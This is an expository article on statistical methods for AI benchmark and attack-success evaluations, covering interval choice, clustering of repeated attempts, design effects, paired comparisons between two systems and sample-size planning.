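Most of this was known by 2001, but evaluators of language models kept using the Wald interval. Bowyer and colleagues therefore tested the methods again at the sizes of specialized AI benchmarks. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 artificial datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for 80,000 in total. They computed every type of interval for every dataset, at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%. They repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds, and the coverage figures hardly changed.

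Bowyer and colleagues found 92.5% coverage for the Wald interval at 100 questions, close to Agresti and Coull's 92.2%. The *bootstrap* also fell short of 95%. It draws a new dataset of the same size from the observed results, with replacement, and recomputes the score. After 10,000 such draws, the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the scores. If the data contain no successes, every new dataset also contains none, so the interval again has zero width. The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior both had coverage close to the intended level, even in small tests. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either one and consider the Clopper-Pearson interval too wide.

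The main experiment could not have shown poor average coverage for the Bayesian interval, because it drew the true rates from a uniform distribution and the Bayesian analysis used the same distribution as its prior. When the two match, a 95% credible interval must have an average coverage of exactly 95%. The Wilson interval uses no prior, so its good result is more informative.

Bowyer and colleagues anticipated the problem and ran further tests in which they kept the uniform prior but chose the true rates differently. In three of these tests, the rates clustered around 50%, 83% or 17%. In others, they fixed the true rate at 50%, 80% or 95% and generated 3,000 datasets for each. The mismatch affected coverage, mainly by making the Bayesian intervals too wide, but this effect shrank fairly quickly as the datasets grew. Bayesian coverage generally did not fall below the Wald interval's and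 was often better.

These tests address the objection for moderate success rates, but they don't focus on the very low rates that matter for attacks. We can calculate from the formula that, with 100 attempts and a true rate of 0.2%, the uniform-prior interval contains the true rate only if no attempt succeeds, because one success puts the lower limit at 0.24%. The coverage is therefore 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. When the interval misses the true rate, it overstates the risk, as with the Wilson interval. An evaluator who has good reason to expect very low rates could choose a prior that favours them, but would have to defend that choice to readers who may suspect that it makes the system look safer than it is.

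### When the central limit theorem is good enough

Miller recommends intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) when a test has a large number of questions, though he doesn't say how large. For right-or-wrong scores, this means the Wald interval. Bowyer and colleagues replied in part to Miller with *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*. The disagreement is narrower than the first half of that title suggests, since both positions depend on the number of questions. Both papers also advise against the bootstrap for a simple average, Miller because he considers it unnecessary.

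With thousands of questions and a score that is not extreme, the choice of interval makes no practical difference. The midpoint of the Wilson interval differs from the score by (½ − *s*) × *z*²/(*n* + *z*²). For a score of 12%, that is 1.4 percentage points with 100 questions, 0.5 points with 300, 0.15 points with 1,000 and 0.03 points with 5,000. For scores in the middle of the range, it is therefore reasonable to stop worrying about the choice at a few hundred questions.

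When successes are rare, however, a few hundred attempts are far too few. For a true rate of 0.5%, Brown and colleagues calculated that the Wald interval's coverage was only 85.2% with 954 attempts and 89.8% with 1,876. Tests of those sizes would produce only about five and nine successes, respectively. The number of successes or failures, whichever is smaller, is a better guide to whether the Wald interval is reliable than the number of questions.

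Bowyer and colleagues deliberately avoid naming a cut-off. They argue that evaluators may as well use the better methods at every size, since these are just as easy to run and perform no worse on large tests. For a single success rate, this is convincing, because common statistical software computes the Wilson interval in one line. Miller's approach has a different advantage, which is that it works for any average, including partial marks, and extends to clustered questions and paired comparisons. The Wilson formula handles only a proportion. (Bowyer and colleagues also report poor coverage from central-limit intervals in small tests with grouped questions, paired models or metrics that are not averages.)

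The Wilson interval is the best default for a success rate from independent observations. Clopper-Pearson is preferable when someone needs guaranteed coverage. An interval from a Beta posterior is preferable when readers want a probability statement about the success rate and will accept the prior.

### What *n* has to count

All of these formulas require *n* to be the number of independent observations. If the evaluator enters all of system A's attempts (60 successes in 500) into the Wilson formula, the interval is 9.4% to 15.1%. That is about half as wide as it should be for the whole pool (roughly 6% to 18%) and about twice as wide as it should be for these 100 requests alone (10.6% to 13.4%). Counting the wrong thing as an observation moves the ends of the 500-attempt interval by up to about 3 percentage points, whereas switching from Wald to Wilson moves them by at most 0.3.

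## How does the interval change when observations come in groups?

The evaluator can get a correct interval for the wider pool from system A's 500 attempts either by estimating how many independent attempts they are equivalent to, or by treating each request as a single observation.

### How many independent observations a cluster is worth

The *intraclass correlation* measures how strongly observations in the same cluster agree, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (always). It equals the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. For system A, the between-item variance is 0.0815 and the average within-item variance is 0.025, so the intraclass correlation is 0.0815/0.1065, or about 0.77.

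To see what this does to a score, suppose that *n* observations fall into equal clusters of size *m*. Each observation has variance *v*, and any two in the same cluster have covariance *ρv*, where *ρ* is the intraclass correlation. The variance of their total is the sum of the *n* variances and the covariances of all the pairs. Pairs from different clusters add nothing. Each observation has *m* − 1 partners in its own cluster, so the total variance is *nv*(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*). With independent observations it would have been *nv*. The ratio of the two is the *design effect*:

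design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × intraclass correlation

effective sample size = *n* / design effect

If observations in a cluster always agree, the design effect equals the cluster size *m*, and the effective sample size is the number of clusters. If they agree no more often than chance would predict, clustering does not widen the interval. For system A, the design effect is about 4.1, so the 500 attempts give about as much information as 122 independent ones.

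A weak correlation within clusters can matter when the clusters are large. *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* describes a survey with 30 clusters of 30 members and a design effect of 2. A correlation of only 1/29, or about 0.03, is enough to double the variance in this way.

When clusters differ in size, *m* should be the cluster size averaged over observations, which is larger than the average over clusters. For example, if a reading test has one passage with 20 questions and five passages with 4 each, the average over passages is 6.7 questions. But *m* should be 12, because half the questions belong to the passage with 20 and half belong to passages with 4.

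An evaluator shouldn't borrow a design effect from another system, even one tested on the same questions. The job-search company Indeed ran five small language models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, five times with step-by-step reasoning and five times without. On the mathematics questions, the estimated intraclass correlation of the difference between the two ways of answering was 0.89 for one model and 0.02 for another.

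### The clustered standard error

Miller's *clustered standard error* needs no separate estimate of the correlation and allows clusters of any size. It starts from the same sum over pairs. For each pair of observations in the same cluster, the evaluator estimates the covariance by multiplying their distances from the overall score. Adding these products within a cluster gives the square of the cluster's summed distances, so

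clustered variance = ( sum over clusters of ( sum of ( *s*ᵢ − *s* ) within the cluster )² ) / *n*²

where *s*ᵢ is one result and *s* is the overall score. The standard error is the square root. Miller reaches the same formula by treating the average as a regression that contains only a constant.

In system A, a request that succeeded five times has five distances of 0.88, which sum to 4.4 and contribute 4.4² = 19.36. A request that never succeeded contributes 0.36. All 100 requests together contribute 214, and 72% of this comes from the eight requests that always succeeded. The variance is 214/500², so the standard error is 2.93 percentage points. The precision of A's score therefore depends largely on how many requests of this kind were sampled.

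Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests with several questions per passage, and MGSM has 250 school math problems, each in ten languages. The last three columns are calculated from his figures. For DROP and RACE-H, the implied correlations are calculated as if every passage in a test had the same number of questions.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ naive standard error | Design effect | Effective sample size | Implied correlation |
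|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | about 1,030 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | about 710 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | about 2,890 | 0.09 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but it measures a model's average score only as precisely as if it had about a third as many questions as RACE-H. Miller concludes that the reading-test intervals in the technical report for Meta's Llama 3 models were probably too narrow, because they were calculated without grouping questions by passage. He recommends printing the number of clusters next to the number of questions.

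When every cluster has the same size, it is simpler to apply the simple-average method to the cluster averages. For system A, this gave a standard error of 2.94 points, instead of 2.93, because it divides by 99 rather than 100. With 100 clusters, the *t*-distribution multiplier is 1.984 instead of 1.96, and the interval runs from 6.2% to 17.8%.

The other method puts the effective sample size into the Wilson formula. A score of 12% with an effective sample size of 122 gives an interval of 7.4% to 19.0%, compared with the naive 9.4% to 15.1%. The two corrected intervals are almost the same width, but the Wilson interval is about a percentage point higher because its midpoint moves towards 50%. The *t* interval also works for partial marks. For a low success rate, the Wilson interval is usually better because it can't extend below zero.

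### Choosing the level of clustering

Requests on the same topic, in the same language or by the same writer may tend to succeed together, and an evaluator could cluster by any of these. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the choice depends on how researchers drew the sample and assigned treatments, not on which correlations exist.

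A survey that estimates an average from a random sample of people does not need to cluster by state. People in the same state may resemble each other, but a random sample includes each state in roughly the right proportion, and so would a repeat of the survey. Clustering by state would therefore widen the interval for no reason. Similarly, an evaluator who draws 500 requests at random and tries each once does not need to cluster by topic, even if the system succeeds far more often on some topics. System A's evaluator drew 100 requests and made five attempts at each, so the evaluator needs to cluster the attempts by request.

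So comparing the clustered and unclustered standard errors can't answer the question. An earlier version with the same title, by Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), shows this with an artificial population of 10 million units in 100 groups. A coin toss decided whether each unit received a treatment, which added 1 to the outcome in half the groups and subtracted 1 in the others. In a random sample of about 100,000 units, the clustered standard error of the average effect was 0.100 and the ordinary one was 0.004. Over 10,000 such samples, the ordinary intervals had accurate coverage and the clustered ones were far too wide.

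Abadie and colleagues were responding to common advice, which they quote from a survey by Cameron and Miller, to prefer larger clusters until there are too few of them. That advice makes more sense when nobody knows how a benchmark's questions were collected. If the questions might have come from a few dozen websites, clustering the interval by website is a reasonable check. But a large difference between the clustered and unclustered standard errors doesn't confirm that the questions were sampled that way.

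A reading test may have several questions per passage and several attempts per question. If the test's builders sampled passages, the evaluator should cluster by passage. Attempts at the same question also share a passage, so this accounts for correlation between attempts as well as between questions. A second correction for attempts would count some of that correlation twice.

Categories that an evaluator chooses on purpose are fixed *strata*, not clusters, because another evaluator who repeated the test would use the same ones. Only the choice of requests within them can vary. Suppose that system A's 100 requests consist of 20 from each of five categories named in a policy, and that the 100 attempts in each category produced 30, 12, 10, 5 and 3 successes. Measuring each request's distance from its own category's average gives a standard error of 2.84 points, slightly less than before. If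 the evaluator wrongly clustered by category, the standard error would be 4.79 points, and the *t* interval for five clusters would run from −1% to 25%. That interval would treat the five categories as a sample from a larger set that includes categories outside the policy. In MGSM, the languages are also fixed, while each problem and its ten translations form a cluster.

Attack tests often combine each request with each of several *templates*, wordings meant to get past a system's defences. Two results can then be correlated because they share a request or a template. If the evaluator wants to generalize to new requests and new templates, the interval has to account for both. *Two-way clustering* adds the variance clustered by request to the variance clustered by template, then subtracts the variance clustered by request-template combination, which would otherwise be counted twice.

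The number of templates can limit the precision. If the success rates of templates have a standard deviation of 10 points, ten templates contribute 10/√10, or 3.2 points, to the standard error, no matter how many requests the evaluator adds. If the claim covers only those ten templates, the evaluator treats them as fixed and clusters by request alone.

The usual clustered standard error assumes that the sample includes only a tiny part of the population's clusters. If a test includes most of them, the standard error can be much too large, as Abadie and colleagues show. They estimated the effect of college on earnings from US census data on 2.6 million people. The standard error was 0.0012 without clustering and 0.0269 with clustering by state, but 0.0035 after a correction for having data from every state.

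For an average score, a simple version of this correction from standard survey theory multiplies the between-item variance by the share of the population's clusters that the evaluator did not draw. If system A's 100 requests came at random from a bank of 400, and the claim is about that bank, the standard error falls from 2.94 to 2.57 points. If the bank contained only those 100 requests, the between-item variance would disappear and the standard error would be 0.71 points, the figure for benchmark accuracy.

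Clustering can also come from the experiment's design, when it assigns whole groups to a treatment. For example, if an evaluator randomly gives each of 30 human attackers access to a system either with or without a safety filter, all of an attacker's results fall under one condition. A comparison of the conditions then has to cluster by attacker, even if every attack uses a freshly drawn request.

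### Resampling whole clusters

The *cluster bootstrap* works like the ordinary bootstrap, except that it draws whole clusters and keeps all the observations in each one. For system A, resampling requests gives an interval of roughly 6.6% to 18%, close to the *t* interval but shifted slightly upwards because the request averages are skewed.

There are several plausible ways to resample grouped data, and most of them go wrong. Indeed compared them on a simulated model that sorted inputs into four categories with a true accuracy of 70%. These are the results for 200 inputs with five runs each, over 2,000 simulated tests:

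| What each resample contains | Coverage of the 95% interval | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Whole inputs with all five runs | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
| Inputs, then five resampled runs from each | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
| Inputs, then one run from each | 100.0% | 12.7 points |
| Inputs, each with the majority answer of its five runs | 0.0% | 8.9 points |

Resampling the runs as well as the inputs counts the variation between runs twice, because each input's average over its five runs already includes that variation. This inflates the standard error more when the intraclass correlation is low, as it was in this simulation (about 0.025). For system A, where the correlation is 0.77, resampling the runs too would raise the standard error by only about 2%.

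Scoring each question by majority vote changes the quantity being estimated. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each two-choice question correctly, the majority of three independent runs is right 78% of the time. An interval around 78% is fine for a product that takes a vote, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of a product that answers once.

Indeed also tried the normal approximation on the input averages and got 94.7% coverage, with intervals almost exactly as wide as those from the cluster bootstrap. The bootstrap therefore adds little for a plain success rate with hundreds of clusters and is mainly useful for more complicated scores.

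### When there are few clusters

Every method so far estimates the variance from differences between clusters, so a test with 1,000 questions on five long documents has only five useful numbers for the estimate. With so few clusters, the interval is too narrow for two reasons. First, the overall score is calculated from the same clusters, so they are closer to it on average than to the true value. This reduces the variance estimate, on average, to (*G* − 1)/*G* of its correct value for *G* clusters of equal size. Second, the estimated standard error varies a lot from sample to sample, and the figure 1.96 does not account for that. If the cluster averages are normally distributed, the interval from Miller's formula and 1.96 covers the true value about 85% of the time with five clusters, 90% with ten and 93% with twenty.

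The small-sample correction CR2 deals with the first problem. For an average score, it divides each cluster's squared sum by 1 minus the cluster's share of all observations. A passage with 30% of the questions pulls the overall score towards its own average, so CR2 increases its contribution by 43%. With clusters of equal size, CR2 gives exactly the standard error of the cluster averages, which is why system A's 2.93 points became 2.94. The *t*-distribution with *G* − 1 degrees of freedom deals with the second problem. It replaces 1.96 with 2.78 for five clusters, 2.26 for ten and 2.09 for twenty.

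Together, the two corrections restore 95% coverage when the clusters are equal and their averages are roughly normal. The averages are not roughly normal when success rates are near zero, because most clusters then average exactly zero. The intervals can also become too wide to be useful. When Bowyer and colleagues tried *t* intervals for the difference between two models on very small independent samples, coverage improved, but the average width exceeded 100 percentage points.

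The cluster bootstrap doesn't solve the problem of having few clusters. Its variance is too small by the same factor of (*G* − 1)/*G*, and its usual percentile interval has no equivalent of the *t* correction. Five clusters also allow only 126 different resamples. As Indeed notes, Field and Welsh (2007) studied far fewer clusters and found that this bootstrap consistently underestimated the variance. The favourable results in Indeed all come from tests with at least 100 inputs, so they don't contradict this finding.

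### Is there a ready-made method for small grouped tests?

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tests with grouped questions. They drew a model's overall success rate uniformly between 0 and 1, then gave each group of questions its own success rate, scattered around the overall one by an amount that was also random. In small datasets, neither the ordinary central-limit interval nor the clustered one reached its intended coverage. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, which ignored the groups, also failed. Only a Bayesian interval that modelled the groups had the right coverage at every size.

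That Bayesian method, a simple hierarchical model, starts with thousands of random pairs of guesses at the overall success rate and the amount of scatter between groups. It weights each pair by how probable it makes the observed number of correct answers in each group, then takes the middle 95% of the weighted success rates as the interval. As in the independent case, the simulation favoured this method by generating the data from its own prior. The simulated groups were also unusually uniform, with an intraclass correlation that averages about 0.6, higher than the values implied for any of Miller's three tests. We would still expect poor coverage from the clustered formula with so few groups, but the size of the shortfall may be different on a typical reading test.

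Survey statisticians have had frequentist methods for clustered data for decades, although Bowyer and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, there are "no readily available frequentist methods" tailored to such data. A household survey that samples towns and then people raises the same problem. Franco et al. (2014) describe the general method, which is to estimate the design effect, divide the sample size by it, and use the result as the sample size in a binomial interval. They report that Korn and Graubard studied four such intervals in 1998, for surveys with few expected successes, and recommended an adjusted Clopper-Pearson interval.

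The adjustment accounts for the design effect being an estimate. It multiplies the effective sample size by the square of a ratio of two *t* values, one based on the number of observations and the other on the number of clusters. For system A, this reduces the effective sample size from 122 to about 120, and the interval is 6.8% to 19.2%. With 500 attempts, the adjustment would reduce the effective sample size by a quarter if there were ten clusters and by half if there were five.

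Statistical software includes these methods. In SAS, *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure* applies Korn and Graubard's adjustment to five kinds of interval, including Wilson and Clopper-Pearson. By default, SAS uses the actual sample size if the adjusted effective sample size is larger. In the free statistical language R, the function *svyciprop* offers a Clopper-Pearson interval based on an effective sample size. It also offers an interval based on Rao and Scott's work, which contains the success rates that fit the data reasonably well under the binomial distribution, with the measure of fit rescaled to allow for clustering.

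So Bowyer and colleagues are wrong about availability, but they may still be right about the smallest tests. Their comparison did not include the survey methods, which need data good enough to estimate a design effect. If every attempt in every cluster fails, the estimated variance is zero and the design effect can't be calculated, so clustered attacks with no successes need separate treatment. With a few dozen clusters and some successes in several of them, the adjusted Clopper-Pearson or Wilson interval is a sensible choice. With less data than that, a Bayesian model can still produce an interval, but its prior will strongly influence the result.

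### When a published score leaves out the clusters

The explanatory guide to *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* says that when observations are grouped, researchers should use the design effect to correct standard errors and confidence intervals. Its example is a blood pressure study that reported design effects between 1.8 and 2.0. AI evaluations, by contrast, often report only a score and the number of questions, without saying how the questions were grouped.

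A reader can still calculate how much clustering would overturn a claim. *Lipid Indicators and Low Bone Mass Among Taiwanese Adults*, a health study whose data lacked the necessary survey information, calculated a *critical design effect* for each result. This is (*z*/1.96)², where *z* is the distance between the estimate and the value in question, measured in naive standard errors. Suppose a contract requires system A's success rate to be at most 8%, and someone claims that the 500 attempts prove a breach. The score of 12% is 2.75 naive standard errors above the limit, so the critical design effect is about 2.0. With five attempts per request, an intraclass correlation above 0.25 would overturn the claim, and system A's is 0.77.

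## How should two systems tested on the same questions be compared?

With attempts clustered by request, the interval for the attack success rate runs from 6.2% to 17.8% for system A and from 3.2% to 12.8% for system B. The intervals overlap, and each contains the other system's score. It would still be wrong to conclude that the evaluation has shown no difference between the systems, because both faced the same 100 requests.

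### Why overlapping intervals do not settle the question

A *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two systems really had the same success rate. By convention, a difference is statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a guide to household health surveys, explains that if two 95% intervals don't overlap, a formal test will give a p-value below 5%. The p-value can also be below 5% when the intervals overlap. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists "overlap means no significant difference" as a common misreading.

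Two intervals of the form score ± 1.96 standard errors are separate only if the scores differ by more than 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B), where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors. But the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is smaller than the sum. If the two standard errors are equal, the gap at which the intervals separate is 41% larger than the gap needed for significance at the 5% level. The gap needed is usually smaller still when the systems answer the same questions.

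### The paired standard error

To use the pairing, the evaluator subtracts B's score from A's on each item and treats the *n* differences as a single sample. Their average equals the difference between the two overall scores, so pairing changes the standard error but not the estimate. The standard error is now the standard deviation of the differences divided by √*n*.

The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. Dividing by *n* and taking the square root gives

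paired standard error = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 *r* SE_A SE_B )

where *r* is the correlation between the two systems' item scores. If the two standard errors are equal, pairing reduces the variance by exactly the share *r*. A correlation of 0.5 halves it.

The correlation comes entirely from the items, because on any given item A's luck is independent of B's. The two scores move together only to the extent that the same items are easy or hard for both systems. Miller expects this of most pairs of language models, even unrelated ones, and therefore calls pairing a "free" reduction in variance. A negative correlation is possible, for example if two systems have defences against different kinds of attack. The paired interval is then wider than the unpaired one, but it is still the correct one.

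### A minus B, three ways

System A scores 4 percentage points higher than system B. This difference is an estimate for the whole pool of requests, and the table gives three intervals for it. The first uses a multiplier of 1.96, and the other two use 1.984, the *t*-distribution value for 100 requests.

| Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval for A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 attempts per system independent, unpaired | 1.89 points | 0.3 to 7.7 points |
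| Clustered by request, unpaired | 3.81 | −3.6 to 11.6 |
| Request averages, paired | 1.27 | 1.5 to 6.5 |

The first calculation contains two errors: treating repeated attempts as independent makes the standard error too small, and ignoring that both systems received the same requests makes it too large. The resulting interval excludes zero, but it would still exclude zero if the evaluator had tested B on a different set of 100 requests and got the same totals. In that case the second row would be correct, and the data would not support a claim that the systems differ.

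The second calculation corrects only one of the errors. It still allows for the possibility that A got more of the dangerous requests than B by chance, which cannot happen when both systems get the same requests.

The third calculation is correct for this design. The two systems' request averages have a correlation of 0.91, so pairing removes 89% of the variance. With a separate set of requests for each system, an evaluator would need about 900 requests per system to get the same precision. The interval excludes zero because nearly all the nonzero differences favour A. The two systems had the same number of successes on 86 requests, A had more on 13, and B had more on one. If A and B had been equally likely to do better on each of those 14 requests, a split at least this uneven would have had a probability of about 0.2%.

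The evaluator has to average each system's attempts on each request before subtracting one system's average from the other's. A's first attempt at a request is no more closely related to B's first attempt than to B's fourth, so the data contain 100 pairs, not 500.

If the claim concerns only these 100 requests, the standard error depends only on the within-item variances, which are 0.025 for A and 0.019 for B. The standard error is √(0.044/500), or 0.94 points, and the interval is 2.2 to 5.8 points. Pairing makes no difference here, because the difficulty of fixed requests doesn't vary from one repetition to the next.

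### How much pairing gains in practice

The gain from pairing depends on how strongly the paired results are correlated. *Comparing paired vs non-paired statistical methods of analyses* simulated medical studies that matched treated patients with similar untreated ones. Ignoring the matching typically made the 95% intervals 5% to 17% longer and raised their coverage to between 96% and 98%. AI evaluations can be paired more closely than this, because both systems can receive exactly the same question, while patients with similar records are only loosely alike. For A and B, ignoring the pairing makes the interval three times as long.

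Pairing works best when each model also answers every question many times, because averaging the answers reduces the randomness that pairing leaves. Wang gives the example of two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. With one answer per problem and no pairing, their scores must differ by about 12 points for the difference to be significant. Either pairing or averaging many answers per problem reduces this to about 8 points. Doing both reduces it to 2 to 4 points for a typical pair of models.

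Wang's two training runs on SWE-bench Verified show the same effect in real data. An unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference between the runs. The paired analysis put the difference at 1.7 standard errors from zero, and averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5. (A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model during training, so the averaged result describes a stretch of training and not one finished model.)

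### Paired questions that come in clusters

If the test's builders sampled passages with several questions each, the evaluator uses the same clustered formula as for a single system, but replaces each question's score with the difference between the two systems' scores on that question, and the overall score with the average difference. The same corrections for a small number of clusters apply.

The design effect for the difference between two systems' scores can be very different from the design effect for either score. A passage that is equally hard for both systems lowers both scores on all its questions, but subtracting one score from the other cancels this effect. Any tendency for one system to do better on particular passages remains in the differences. The evaluator therefore has to calculate the design effect from the differences rather than from the separate scores.

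In Miller's example of two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, only Galleon has a lead distinguishable from chance, even though Dreadnought leads on two of the three tests and by larger margins. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, a mathematics test, with a paired interval of 1.2 to 3.8 points. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval and 2.7 on MGSM, the school mathematics test in ten languages, but both intervals include zero, after clustering by problem on MGSM.

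### Yes/no outcomes

Sometimes each system has a single yes/no result per item. In the running example, the evaluator might count a request as broken if at least one of its five attempts succeeded, which is a different measure from the rate per attempt. A then has 18 broken requests and B has 13:

| | Broken on B | Not broken on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Broken on A** | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| **Not broken on A** | 1 | 81 | 82 |
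| **Total** | 13 | 87 | 100 |

The 93 requests with the same result on both systems do not show which system is weaker. *McNemar's test* uses only the seven *discordant* requests, which broke one system but not the other. If the systems were equally vulnerable, each discordant request would be equally likely to have broken either one. The exact p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as 6 to 1 in either direction, which is 2 × (1 + 7)/128 = 0.125.

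This test has several versions. The *asymptotic* version divides the difference between the two discordant counts by the square root of their sum. Here that is 5/√7, or 1.89, and the normal curve gives a p-value of 0.059. The *mid-p* version subtracts the probability of the observed split (7/128) from the exact p-value, which gives 0.070.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) calculates how often each version of the test would find a difference where none exists, using a 5% significance level and 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test had an average false positive rate of only 2.0%, so it misses many real differences. The asymptotic test averaged 4.3% and exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, with a maximum of 5.4%. The mid-p test averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%.

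Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test and advise against ever reporting the exact test or the *continuity-corrected* test, which adjusts the asymptotic test to approximate the exact one. The *evalci* software from Chandrahas uses the exact test when there are fewer than 25 discordant pairs and the continuity-corrected test otherwise, so its McNemar p-values will tend to be too large. Someone who needs a strict guarantee on the false positive rate might still prefer the exact test, but most evaluators should use the mid-p test.

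None of these tests shows a significant difference at the 5% level, although the paired interval for the rate per attempt clearly excluded zero. Reducing five attempts to a single yes or no discards information. For example, the yes/no analysis counts a request that succeeded five times on A and once on B as a tie.

### Score intervals for a paired difference

A p-value doesn't show how large the difference might be. The simplest interval for yes/no data uses the paired standard error, √( ( (*b* + *c*)/*n* − *d*² )/*n* ), where *b* and *c* are the two discordant counts and *d* is the difference between the scores. For a difference of 5 points, the interval is −0.1 to 10.1 points. This is the paired version of the Wald interval and has similar weaknesses. For example, it shrinks to a single point at zero if no pairs are discordant.

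Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, judged the existing methods inadequate and proposed better ones. His best-known interval starts with a separate Wilson interval for each system. It then combines them with the paired standard error formula, using the distances from each score to the ends of its Wilson interval in place of the standard errors:

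lower limit = *d* − √( *a*² − 2 *r* *a* *b* + *b*² )

In this formula, *a* is the distance from A's score down to its lower Wilson limit, *b* is the distance from B's score up to its upper Wilson limit, and *r* is the correlation between the two systems' yes/no results, with a small correction towards zero. The upper limit of Newcombe's interval instead uses the distances from A's score up to its upper Wilson limit and from B's score down to its lower one. For the running example, the interval runs from −0.7 to 11.2 points.

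Tango's interval extends Wilson's reasoning more directly. It contains every candidate value for the true difference that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed difference, with the standard error calculated as if that candidate were the true value. Here the interval runs from −0.2 to 11.6 points. For a true difference of zero, the calculation is the same as the asymptotic McNemar test, so the interval excludes zero exactly when the test rejects it at the 5% level.

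*Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* describes a simulation by Wenzel and Zapf in which Tango's interval was among the best for comparing two medical tests on the same patients. Either interval is a sensible default for paired yes/no results from independent items.

### Small paired tests

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated paired comparisons, using the same four test sizes and again drawing true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each question, they drew one number per model from two correlated normal distributions and counted a model's answer as correct if its number was above zero. They set the means of the distributions to produce the chosen success rates. The correlation varied between simulations and was usually positive.

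In small tests, every non-Bayesian method tried, including the bootstrap and the paired interval based on the central limit theorem, had coverage well below its intended level. The Bayesian interval that modelled the pairing performed much better. Like the Bayesian interval for grouped questions, it comes from weighted random guesses, but here each guess covers the two models' success rates and the correlation between the models. The guesses also give the probability that one model is better than the other.

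As in the other experiments, the main simulation drew its true values from the prior that the Bayesian method assumed. Further tests with different success rates were less favourable to that method but did not reverse the result. The Bayesian and central-limit intervals had very similar coverage when the two models had the same true rate, but the Bayesian interval was more reliable when the rates differed. This suggests that the central-limit interval is less of a problem for testing whether two models differ than for estimating the size of the difference.

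Bowyer and colleagues recommend the paired Bayesian interval and suggest a Bayesian interval that ignores the pairing as a simpler alternative. The simpler interval will usually be too wide when the two systems' results are positively correlated. The paper doesn't report results for Newcombe's or Tango's paired intervals, so its experiment doesn't show that a small paired test needs a Bayesian analysis.

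### How many questions a comparison needs

An evaluator can calculate before the test how large a difference it is likely to detect. Suppose that the evaluator wants an 80% chance of a significant result, which statisticians call a *power* of 80%. The observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.80 in total. Miller's sample-size formula follows from this:

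*n* = 2.80² × ( *ω*² + *σ*_A²/*K*_A + *σ*_B²/*K*_B ) / *δ*²

Here *δ* is the smallest difference worth detecting, and *ω*² is the variance across items of the difference between the two systems' expected scores. The *σ*² terms are the average within-item variances, and *K*_A and *K*_B are the numbers of attempts per item. If the items come in clusters, the variances must be the clustered versions.

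In Miller's first example, *ω*² is 1/9 and the answers have no random variation. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes 969 questions, and he concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. His second example has 198 questions, the same *ω*² and a within-item variance of 1/6 for each model. Increasing the attempts per question from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

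The value of 1/9 is an arithmetic slip and should be 1/12. Miller derives it for two models whose expected scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.5. Each variance is 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so the variance of the difference is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12. A value of 1/9 would correspond to a correlation of 1/3. With 1/12, the first example needs 727 questions instead of 969, and the detectable differences in the second become 12.9 and 6.8 points. The formula is correct, and its results depend strongly on the assumed correlation.

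For systems A and B, *ω*² is only 0.0074, while the two within-item variances add up to 0.044. The table gives the number of requests needed to detect a true difference of 2 points with 80% power, assuming that new requests resemble the existing ones:

| Design | Requests needed |
|---|---|
| Different requests for each system, 5 attempts each | about 2,850 per system |
| Same requests, 1 attempt each | about 1,010 |
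| Same requests, 5 attempts each | about 320 |

Repeated attempts are much more useful for comparing the two systems than for measuring A's score alone. Unlimited attempts could remove 86% of the variance of the difference, compared with only 23% of the variance of A's score. If adding a request costs the same as one attempt on each system, the best design has two or three attempts per request, whereas a test of A alone would need only one.

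Evaluators should choose a *δ* large enough to affect a decision. Using the difference observed in an earlier test is risky, because observed differences that are significant tend to overestimate the true difference.

### Comparing more than two systems

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of systems, and so does the chance that at least one pair looks different by luck. Four systems make six pairs, and nine make 36. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false positive in 19% of 2,000 simulated evaluations.

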